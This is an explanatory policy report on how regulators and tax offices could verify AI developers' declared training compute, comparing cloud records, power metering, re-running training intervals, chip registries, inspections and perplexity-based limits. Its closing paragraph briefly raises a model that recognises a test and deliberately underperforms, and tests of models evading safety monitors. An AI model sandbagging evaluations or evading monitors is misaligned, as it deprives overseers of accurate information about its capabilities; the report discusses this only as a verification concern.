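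The inference is imprecise, though. If loss falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, roughly as early studies of language models found, then a model trained with 30% less compute has a loss only 1.8% higher, and better data could easily make up the difference. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, so a developer whose methods were four months ahead of its rivals' would look like one that had hidden 30% of its compute. The check is best suited to gross errors, such as a model declared at 10^24 FLOP that performs like models trained with 10^26. Even then, the developer might have an honest explanation, such as distillation from a stronger model.

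### Usage records from cloud companies

In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies keep records for AI regulators and verify what developers report, according to a summary by Erben and colleagues. (Heim also co-wrote the JRC study.) Cloud companies need much of the information anyway for billing and monitoring performance.

Their records can show what type of work a customer did and how much. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks probably trained a large model. A regulator can estimate the amount of compute by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the hours and an assumed utilisation, or more precisely by using data on the traffic between chips. Both methods give only an upper limit on the size of any one run. The 69 million H100-hours in the earlier example could have produced 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed, and the customer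 could have divided that total among several models.

To narrow the limit, the cloud company has to tell training from other work. Training uses energy differently because it includes a backward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, are enough to tell the difference. They recorded nine of these readings once a second during about 1,400 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, and trained a classifier on them.

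The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads that the researchers had disguised and not shown to the classifier beforehand. The experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so they are weak evidence about clusters of tens of thousands.

An error rate of 3% produces many false alarms when most work is not training. If a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs and 500 were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 495 and wrongly flag about 290, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. A regulator could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only customers with enough chip-hours to matter.

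Collecting the readings adds almost no overhead and does not slow the chips. An earlier method that used more detailed measurements made the work take at least 13 times as long. But even a perfect classifier would not give the legal total, because the European Commission also counts the inference that generates attempts for reinforcement learning.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that combining cloud records would expose a training run split across cloud companies only if each company recognised the training on its own chips. If one company classified its share as inference, the combined total would be too low.

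The main obstacles in Europe are legal. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the Commission would need foreign governments' cooperation or a law that applied abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. Honest developers would have a good reason to join if the Commission would otherwise assume that their chips had run at peak speed.

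### The three-stage audit for token taxes

The token tax that Irwin, Wu and Barez propose in *Position* would also rely on cloud companies. The company that runs a developer's model would collect the billed token counts, calculate the tax and report it to the government. It would audit the counts in up to three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed.

The cloud company would first check the developer's token counts against independent logs, without access to the model's internals. If that did not settle the count, it would charge a norm rate based on the average number of tokens that models of that type use, much as Norway taxes oil at a norm price. As a last resort, outside auditors would get full access to the model's generation process. They could then confirm the count directly, but the developer would have to share trade secrets.

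Only full access would work today. Irwin, Wu and Barez describe outside counts and norm rates as unsolved problems. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, so an auditor cannot derive the count from the text alone. Many models also produce hidden reasoning tokens that the auditor never sees. A norm rate depends on knowing which model answered the query, and researchers cannot yet reliably establish that from outside. The audit also fails for a company that runs an open-source model on its own chips, because no cloud company can report it. For that case, Irwin, Wu and Barez recommend research into chip registries and monitoring built into the hardware.

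A tax office may be able to avoid some of this difficulty. Irwin, Wu and Barez define the tax as a percentage of the customer's bill, so for customers who pay by use, the office could calculate it from sales records without a token count. A count would still matter for subscriptions, where the customer pays the same however many tokens the model produces.

Irwin, Wu and Barez concede that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit, but they object to it mainly because it tracks economic value poorly. If a developer halved the FLOP needed to produce 1,000 tokens, its tax would halve although its customers received the same output. This is not a drawback for a safety regulator that wants to know the FLOP. A large FLOP total also requires chips and electricity, which leave records outside the developer's control, whereas the developer chooses how to divide text into tokens.

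### When the cloud company is the developer

When Google trains in its own data centres, no third party can report its compute. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic but also owns a stake in it. Erben and colleagues accept that cloud records are less valuable when the cloud company and the developer are closely integrated or part of the same firm. Irwin, Wu and Barez would apply the same audit requirements to the combined firm, which would leave Google checking itself. Its compute would then be like income that nobody else reports, which is where Danish and American taxpayers cheat most.

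The regulator needs evidence from someone other than the company that filed the report. Electricity suppliers are the obvious source, but the regulator cannot use their monthly bills to separate training from other computing. A meter that takes more frequent readings might make this possible by detecting the power swings of a large training run, which recur about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated power data from a meter that the operator did not control. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more often than utilities usually record. When the operator did not try to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

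A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Combining a whole day's data helps. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, the method still caught at least 87% of runs using the most effective of the eight disguises tested.

In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute. If the same were true of the $139 million run, the developer would spend an extra $129 million to $371 million to avoid a $14 million tax. A meter that can be fooled can therefore still protect a tax, provided that fooling it costs more than paying the tax.

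Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. It detects a regular cycle, so other work with a similar rhythm can be mistaken for training. It shows when a training run took place, but not how many FLOP the run used. A regulator could combine the running time with the number of chips to get an upper limit on FLOP, which would be more useful for an integrated firm than a monthly electricity total.

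The auditor's independence also matters more for these firms, because the auditor has fewer outside records to consult. The regulator could assign and pay the auditors itself, as in the Gujarat trial.

### Re-running part of a declared run

The most direct check on a declared run is to repeat part of it. Shavit proposed a version of this in 2023 for enforcing rules on large training runs. Chips would log their activity, inspectors would regularly examine the logs, and governments would monitor the chip supply so that none went uninspected. Later researchers have developed methods for repeating the runs.

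A regulator cannot simply train the whole model again and compare the result. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different parameters, and both are valid. But if the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, a few steps of training give the same result each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

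During training, the developer saves copies of the parameters at regular intervals and records the data used between them. It sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of each copy as soon as the copy is saved, so that it cannot alter the copies later without detection. After training, the regulator picks some intervals at random, repeats the training steps from the saved parameters and checks whether it arrives at the next copy. It can also count the FLOP per interval and multiply by the total number of intervals.

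If a share f of the intervals is false and the regulator re-runs n of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 30% of the intervals are false, ten re-runs would find at least one false interval 97% of the time. If only 1% are false, ten re-runs would find one just 10% of the time, and the regulator would need about 300 for a 95% chance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that random sampling would probably miss a false record with discrepancies at only a few points. Small discrepancies matter less for a tax because they save little money.

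If the developer divided the $139 million run into 1,000 intervals, re-running ten of them would cost about $1.4 million, a tenth of what a 10% tax on the run would raise. The regulator would also need suitable chips and access to the parameters and training data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. It would have to arrange all this before the run started, because a developer that had not saved copies of the parameters during training could not produce them afterwards.

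Re-running confirms the work that a developer declares, but it doesn't show that the declaration is complete. A record that started halfway through training could pass every test and still omit half the compute. The regulator therefore needs a continuous record of training from the random starting parameters to the finished model. It also has to know that nobody could have produced the record with less compute than the declared work requires. Otherwise a developer could claim a large amount of tax-exempt inference that it never ran and use the chips for training.

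### Accounting for all the chip time

Regulators can look for work missing from a report by checking what all the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. Proving directly that a chip was not training is hard, so the regulator instead tries to establish that most of the chip time went to permitted work, partly by re-running samples of that work. It can also rule out chips whose network connections are too slow for a large run.

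At the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example, a declared run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP left 43 million kilowatt-hours unexplained, enough for a further 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s at peak speed. The regulator therefore could not rule out a true total of 1.4 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. If it then re-ran samples of the site's declared inference and confirmed that this work had used 38 million kilowatt-hours, the remaining 5 million could have powered at most 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the true total would be at most about 4.3 × 10^25.

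*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites research that also found that the limit on hidden compute becomes much tighter when the verifier can re-run the declared work. If a tax treats training and inference differently, the regulator should therefore check samples of both. Checking inference would reduce customers' privacy, because it involves their queries.

### Signed statements from the chips

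With attestation, the hardware itself would produce the record. The newest AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how a developer and an evaluator could use it to run code they have both reviewed on data that each keeps private, so that they learn only the result. A regulator might re-run part of the training this way without seeing the model's parameters.

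The Board doubts that confidential computing can resist every attack by a state. A taxpayer trying to cheat is less capable than a state, but may own the chips. Rahman and Tajdari note that an owner controls all the software on its machines, so the hardware would have to prevent it from switching off the readings or replacing them with false ones. A cloud customer has much less control over the machines it uses.

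Data centres could also add devices to existing equipment, such as power meters that detect tampering, or monitors that record how much data passes between chips. These devices can sign their own readings but cannot show what the chips calculated. A future chip could sign a statement about the calculation itself, such as the number of FLOP or the program it ran.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, some experts expect such chips to be produced at scale in two years at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while others think this is impossible. If the optimists are right, cost would hardly be an objection, since one large developer might owe $139 million a year under a 10% tax on research compute. But data centres would keep using older chips for years, and a developer could declare that its unattested chips had done the exempt work.

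A signed FLOP count would help much more with measuring compute than with classifying it, because it would not show whether someone later used the output to train another model.

### Finding undeclared runs

Anyone who wants to train a model above 10^26 FLOP needs many chips in a short time, so a regulator can look for the chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies identify customers above a certain size, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The records could include the customer's owners, corporate structure and intended use. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set out a basic version of this check for foreign customers in 2023, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

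Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters, using companies' announcements, mandatory reports, energy data and satellite images. The same executive order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster a quarter of that size would take 116 days, still a practical length for a training run, and its owner would not have had to report it. To catch every run above the Californian threshold, the map would need a much lower reporting limit.

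In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a registry that would record each advanced chip from the factory to its current owner and check the identity of buyers. They compare verification to a tax audit. One of the paper's eight authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful models. Such a registry is possible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

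A chip registry shows which firms could have done a large run. A firm would need at least 3,200 H100s running at peak speed to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a regulator could ignore firms with fewer unless they also rented chips. But a firm with 100,000 H100s could perform up to 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, so the registry would not help a regulator tell whether one of its runs used 9 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

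### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Registries go out of date if chips move without anyone reporting it. A location check can catch this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position is known. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites the engineer Tim Fist, who expects the method to be accurate to the level of a country. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion could also cause the delay.

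The most advanced U.S. legislation on this is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the act would require exporters to equip high-performance chips with security mechanisms and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026).

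Supporters have since tried to attach the requirement to the annual defence bill. A June amendment in the US House of Representatives (2026) would give the government a year from enactment to require exported chips to carry a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. Negotiators expected to publish the final text in December.

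The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Representative Bill Foster of Illinois said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and may indicate which country the chips are in.

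If the Act becomes law, it will do little to verify compute reports. It covers exported chips, so it would not apply to a developer that trained in Virginia, and it would track where chips are, not what they do. Its main value for a compute tax would be as a precedent. Once the location of exported chips could be verified, Congress could extend the requirement to domestic chips, and a tax office could use the location data to check claims that taxable chips had moved abroad. Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

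### Inspections and whistleblowers

An inspector can count the chips at a site, compare their serial numbers with purchase records, read the meters and question staff. This can expose chips or buildings that a firm left out of its declaration, but once a run is complete, only its records are left to inspect. The timing of inspections also matters. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version of the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The bill might not lead to any inspections, since it would also let the government choose a different mechanism.

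Inspectors cannot examine data centres abroad unless the host government agrees. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that renting capacity there is also a way around checks that depend on tracing chips.

Whistleblowers can report things that meters don't record, such as an instruction to label a training run as customer inference. Erben and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers at cloud companies as well as at developers. The EU's AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which requires confidential reporting channels and forbids retaliation. But the Volkswagen case showed that a large company can keep a deception within a small group for years, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of honesty.

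A federal compute tax would give informants a financial incentive that the safety laws lack. The IRS pays them 15% to 30% of the money it collects when more than $2 million is in dispute. If a developer hid $4.2 million of tax on one run and the IRS recovered it plus a 20% fine, the informant would receive between about $760,000 and $1.5 million. For $42 million of hidden tax on all research compute, the reward would be $7.6 million to $15 million. The tax might therefore give developers a reason to report false figures and their engineers a stronger reason to expose them.

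### Which errors each check can catch

A compute report can be wrong because the FLOP count is too low, or because the firm labelled training as something else, spread one run over several suppliers or sites, or left out a site.

| Check | Low count | Relabelled use | Split run | Hidden site | Cost and readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the developer's estimates | Large gaps only | No | No | No | Very cheap; ready |
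| Measured capability | Gross errors only | Gross errors only | Gross errors only | Only if the model is on the market | Cheap; ready but imprecise |
| Cloud company records | Sets an upper limit | Partly, if the company can recognise training | Yes, if one authority combines the records | No | Cheap; the data exist but few laws require them |
| Fast power meter outside the operator's control | Sets an upper limit | Yes for conventional training, no for generating attempts or data | Shows each site's part | Only once someone has found the site | Modest equipment; tested on simulated data |
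| Re-running samples | Yes, if the history is complete | Yes, if it also covers declared inference | Yes, if the history covers every site | No | About 1% of the run's cost in the example; needs planning before training |
| Attestation | Yes, in principle | Partly | Only if all the chips have it | No | Disputed; full version at least two years away |
| Chip registry and location checks | Sets an upper limit | No | No | Yes, for registered chips | Location checks at prototype stage; US bill covers exports only |
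| Inspections | Sets an upper limit | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, with a right of entry | Staff costs; ready |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cheap; ready but unpredictable |

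## Should tax offices and safety regulators rely on the same number?

Most of these checks work better when someone combines records that different offices hold. A government with a compute tax could go further and have developers declare their FLOP once for both the tax office and the safety regulator, or it could keep the two offices' records separate. The choice affects how much a developer gains from reporting a false figure and how much information it volunteers.

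### What a tax office would add

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax can use existing systems. Firms know how to file and pay, governments know how to audit and enforce, and the auditors are public and fairly independent. Even a small firm can often handle a new tax with its existing accountants, whereas it may have to hire a compliance team to follow AI-specific rules. Safety regulators are still developing their methods, and they struggle to compete with private companies for technical staff.

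A regulator can also use tax records to identify whom to regulate. American fuel refiners and wholesalers must register with the IRS before they handle untaxed fuel, so the IRS already has a list of them. Virginia has something close to such a list for data centres, because most large operators have applied for its sales tax exemption.

Governments tend to demand more accurate measurements when revenue depends on them. Norway requires the meters that record its taxed oil to be accurate to within 0.3%, while the European Commission accepts a 30% error for training compute. But oil flows past a meter, whereas a FLOP total depends on which runs the developer includes. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxing a measurable activity because it avoids disputes over how to define AI. A tax on kilowatt-hours would avoid them, but a tax on training FLOP would bring them into tax law. Courts might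 then settle them faster, because both sides would have money at stake.

Funding oversight is the weakest reason for tax offices and safety regulators to share a figure, because New York already charges large developers a share of its regulator's costs without measuring their compute. A compute tax could, however, raise more than some regulators receive. A 1% tax on one developer's research compute, estimated earlier at $1.4 billion a year, would raise $14 million, compared with the $10 million that Congress set aside for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

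### One figure and two auditors

A second agency's check is more useful for catching a false figure if it is independent of the first. If each agency has a 30% chance of detecting the false figure and they work independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If both rely on the same declaration and logs, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance may stay close to 30%.

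With the fines in New York and California, it would take 52% to 69% to deter a firm from hiding 30% of one large run, so even 51% would fall just short. Under the maximum European fine, less than 1% would be enough.

A shared figure is best protected against misreporting when the firm has a reason to overstate it to one user and understate it to the other. American mortgage lenders ask borrowers to sign a form that lets the lender see a transcript of their tax return. Borrowers who understate their income to reduce their tax therefore risk looking too poor for the loan they want. The economist Mihir Desai has made a similar argument for bringing the profits that companies report to investors closer to those they report for tax.

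With compute, reporting a lower FLOP total reduces the developer's tax and may also put the model below the safety threshold, so the developer faces no tradeoff between the two.

A shared number can also become less informative when nobody lies. In *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity* (2008), Michelle Hanlon, Edward Maydew and Terry Shevlin studied a 1986 US reform that made some companies calculate taxable profit with the accounting method they already used for investors. Afterwards, these companies' reported profits explained less of the movement in their share prices, relative to companies the reform did not affect. Managers had apparently begun to choose their accounting with the tax bill in mind. Calculating profit takes more judgement than counting arithmetic operations, but a FLOP total also depends on choices about utilisation and what counts as training.

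### What sharing does to candour

Aviation has the best evidence on how people report when a regulator might use the report against them. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports. Denmark then made reporting compulsory but confidential and, in most cases, free of penalties. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Part of the rise must come from the new duty to report, so the figures do not show how much of it confidentiality caused.

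In the United States, pilots, controllers and other aviation staff send confidential incident reports to NASA, which cannot punish pilots, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA has collected the reports on the FAA's behalf since 1976, and it removes names before passing on what it learns. The FAA's rules prevent it from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year.

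Unlike near-miss reports, compute figures are already required by law and come from companies rather than frightened individuals. The comparison with near-misses fits better for the safety incidents that developers must also report. Suppose a developer trained an internal model with 10^26 FLOP and declared the work as tax-exempt inference. If the model then caused an incident, an honest report would reveal the training run and expose the developer to $13.9 million in unpaid tax plus a 20% penalty, or about $16.7 million. California's maximum penalty for not reporting the incident is $1 million. A rule like the FAA's would not protect the developer, because it excludes crimes and filing a knowingly false tax return is a crime.

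Honest developers would also become less forthcoming. A cautious developer whose own estimates ran from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP might give the safety regulator the higher figure. If a 10% tax were based on the same figure, reporting the higher one would add about $4 million to the developer's tax bill.

People also react when a tax office shares their information. The IRS had long told immigrants without legal status that it would keep their returns confidential. In April 2025 it agreed to help the immigration authorities find people under removal orders, and in August it gave them addresses for about 47,000 of the 1.28 million people they had asked about. A federal judge ruled in November that sharing the addresses was unlawful. The Budget Lab at Yale projected that the government could lose about $313 billion in tax over ten years, with a range of $147 billion to $479 billion, as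 people stopped filing or moved to cash work.

That is a projection based on assumptions about behaviour, not a count of missing returns. The agreement came a week before the April filing deadline, so the 2025 season is a poor test of its effect. The taxpayers also feared deportation, which is far worse than anything a safety regulator could do to a company. The episode is more useful as evidence about whether government promises can be relied on. A developer that reports freely because the law separates two agencies has to believe that the next government will keep them separate.

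A compute tax might put at risk disclosures like the one Anthropic made on 4 December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them with much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish accepted a competitive disadvantage in publishing this. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes post-training. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more.

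Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had estimated the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both statements may be true if they refer to different models, but outsiders had clearly overestimated the compute used for many of Anthropic's models.

McCandlish's statement is easier to believe because it supports a stricter rule that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. If FLOP were taxed, the same statement would lower the company's tax bill, and officials would have reason to doubt it. But the tax could also encourage disclosure. If a tax office assessed Anthropic on an outside guess of 10^27 FLOP, it would charge about $139 million at a 10% rate, and the company would have reason to open its records to prove a smaller number.

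### What tax secrecy allows

Section 6103 of the US tax code forbids the IRS to disclose returns, or nearly anything else it collects about a taxpayer's liability, unless the code lists an exception. An official who knowingly breaks the rule commits a felony. The exceptions cover state tax departments, some statistical work and criminal investigations, though investigators usually need a court order. None covers routine oversight of AI developers, so California's regulator could not simply ask the IRS for a compute-tax return.

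The IRS is allowed to release totals that do not identify anyone. But because there are only a few large developers, even a national total of taxed FLOP might identify one of them, and each developer could subtract its own figure to learn about the others.

Congress can write a new exception to the tax confidentiality rules in section 6103, as it did in 2019 when it allowed the IRS to send student aid applicants' income data directly to the Education Department if they agree. A safety law could require developers to consent to the IRS sharing their compute-tax data with the regulator. It could also require developers to give the regulator a copy of their compute-tax returns, since section 6103 does not stop taxpayers from showing their returns to others. The regulator would then need the IRS only to confirm that the copy was genuine.

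The European Commission enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but national tax offices would hold the tax data under their own secrecy laws. The Commission would need a legal basis to receive it. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to protect confidential information it collects, which would make it hard to pass developers' figures to tax offices.

### Four ways to arrange it

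Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $181 million and understates its FLOP by 30%, declaring 9.1 × 10^25. Its gain depends on the arrangement. The table assumes a FLOP tax of 10% of the cost of the declared compute.

| Arrangement | Tax saved | Effect on safety duties above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP figure for tax and safety | $5.4 million | The same false figure removes them |
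| Tax on metered power, with a separate FLOP report | None | A false report removes them |
| FLOP tax and FLOP report, with a firewall between the agencies | $5.4 million | None, unless the developer also misleads the regulator |
| FLOP tax, with a safety trigger that does not use compute | $5.4 million | None |

A tax on metered power gives developers no tax reason to understate FLOP, and the utility has its own reasons to read the meter correctly. Developers still have the ordinary reason to stay below a threshold, but they had it before the tax. This works only if the tax treats all electricity alike. If the government exempted inference, a developer would again gain by relabelling training as inference, and its FLOP report would have to match what it told the tax office.

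To raise as much as a 10% tax on the cost of compute, a power tax would have to be about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, 13 times Virginia's rate. At that rate, a developer would have a much stronger reason to train abroad or to generate its own power, which it may also meter itself. Metered power is therefore a good base for a tax meant to raise money, but a more doubtful one for a tax meant to slow AI.

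A firewall between the tax office and the safety regulator protects the safety figure, because a developer can tell the regulator the truth without increasing its tax bill. It doesn't stop the developer from under-reporting compute to the tax office, and the government loses one of its cheapest checks, which is comparing the two numbers. The firewall would also need an explicit legal ban on passing the safety report to the tax office, because the IRS has broad powers to demand records. It can't cover a figure that the developer publishes.

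The government could instead let the tax office share information with the safety regulator, but not the reverse. The regulator could then compare a developer's tax return with its safety report. The developer would have no tax reason to make the report match the return, since the regulator could not tell the tax office about a difference. But the regulator would sometimes know of a tax crime and have to keep quiet. Legislators may find that hard to defend, and a developer might not trust them to keep the rule after the first scandal.

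Lowering the safety threshold also limits the damage from misreporting under any of these arrangements. According to IT之家, Anthropic has since June recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the current American figure. The reported 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP would still be about nine times that threshold, and the developer would have to hide 92% of the run to fall below it. The problem would move to models just above 10^25 FLOP, which are less capable but more numerous. Sacks objects that such a threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and favour richer ones. A revenue test like California's would spare smaller developers the heavier duties, though not all the paperwork.

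### Triggers that do not use compute

One weakness of compute as a trigger is that firms already want to use less of it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts it with bank size, which American law uses to decide how strictly to supervise a bank. Banks generally want to grow, whereas AI developers want the same results from less compute. A threshold gives developers another reason to economise, and so does a compute tax. A developer that responds by finding a more efficient method can report truthfully and still fall below the threshold, perhaps with an equally capable model.

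Revenue is closer to the bank's case. Developers want it to rise, investors want to see it, and customers hold the matching invoices. But a tax on receipts, such as Wyden's, would give some firms a reason to understate it. Suppose a developer that runs its own data centres has $520 million in revenue, all subject to a 3% tax. By hiding 5% of it, the developer would save $780,000 in tax and also fall below the $500 million line in California and New York. A developer with revenue in the billions could not plausibly hide enough to fall below that line, so the problem is limited to mid-sized firms. A revenue trigger also misses a well-funded company that trains a powerful model before it has anything to sell.

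A threshold based on research spending would cover that company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest research spending as a possible trigger for rules that apply to a whole company rather than to each model. A compute tax would give companies a reason to declare less research spending, but the research tax credit would give profitable companies a reason to declare more. Declared compute has no such opposing incentive.

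OpenAI has proposed a trigger taken from the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity, another way of stating the loss described earlier, measured after pre-training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures, accepting that they would help competitors. The figures are logarithms:

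log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

That is within the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, according to a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

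Nobody has proposed taxing perplexity, so a compute tax would give developers no reason to falsify it. A limit on perplexity would, because they could evade it by making a model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero. An inspector would notice that at once but might miss a subtler version. Larsen et al. would want auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

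Developers also measure in different units. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, so that −ln p totals 1,200 for both. If one developer divides the page into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 0.92 and 0.71, and only the second appears close to Pachocki's range. Token taxes have the same flaw, but it is easier to fix here. A regulator could test every model on the same text and divide by the number of words, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a test fairly easily.

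Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could therefore push developers towards more of that training, which has safety problems of its own.

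Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's figures. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses of about 0.902 to 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to summarise capability tests, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

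Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same gap among models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, capabilities still rose about half as fast as they did among the best such models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially once a cap made every developer focus on the later stages of training.

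FLOP totals and perplexity miss different kinds of progress. A FLOP total includes reinforcement learning but misses better algorithms, which is how Anthropic's models stayed below 10^26. Perplexity reflects better pre-training algorithms but not anything done after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. But GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's perplexity graph, despite nearly three years of progress between them.

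Kaplan would combine several measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would confirm them. No tax depends on these measures, but a developer facing a limit would still want low scores, and a model that recognised a test might do worse on purpose. Test scores would be easier to check than FLOP in one respect, because the regulator can repeat a test for as long as the developer keeps the model but cannot recount the arithmetic of a finished run.
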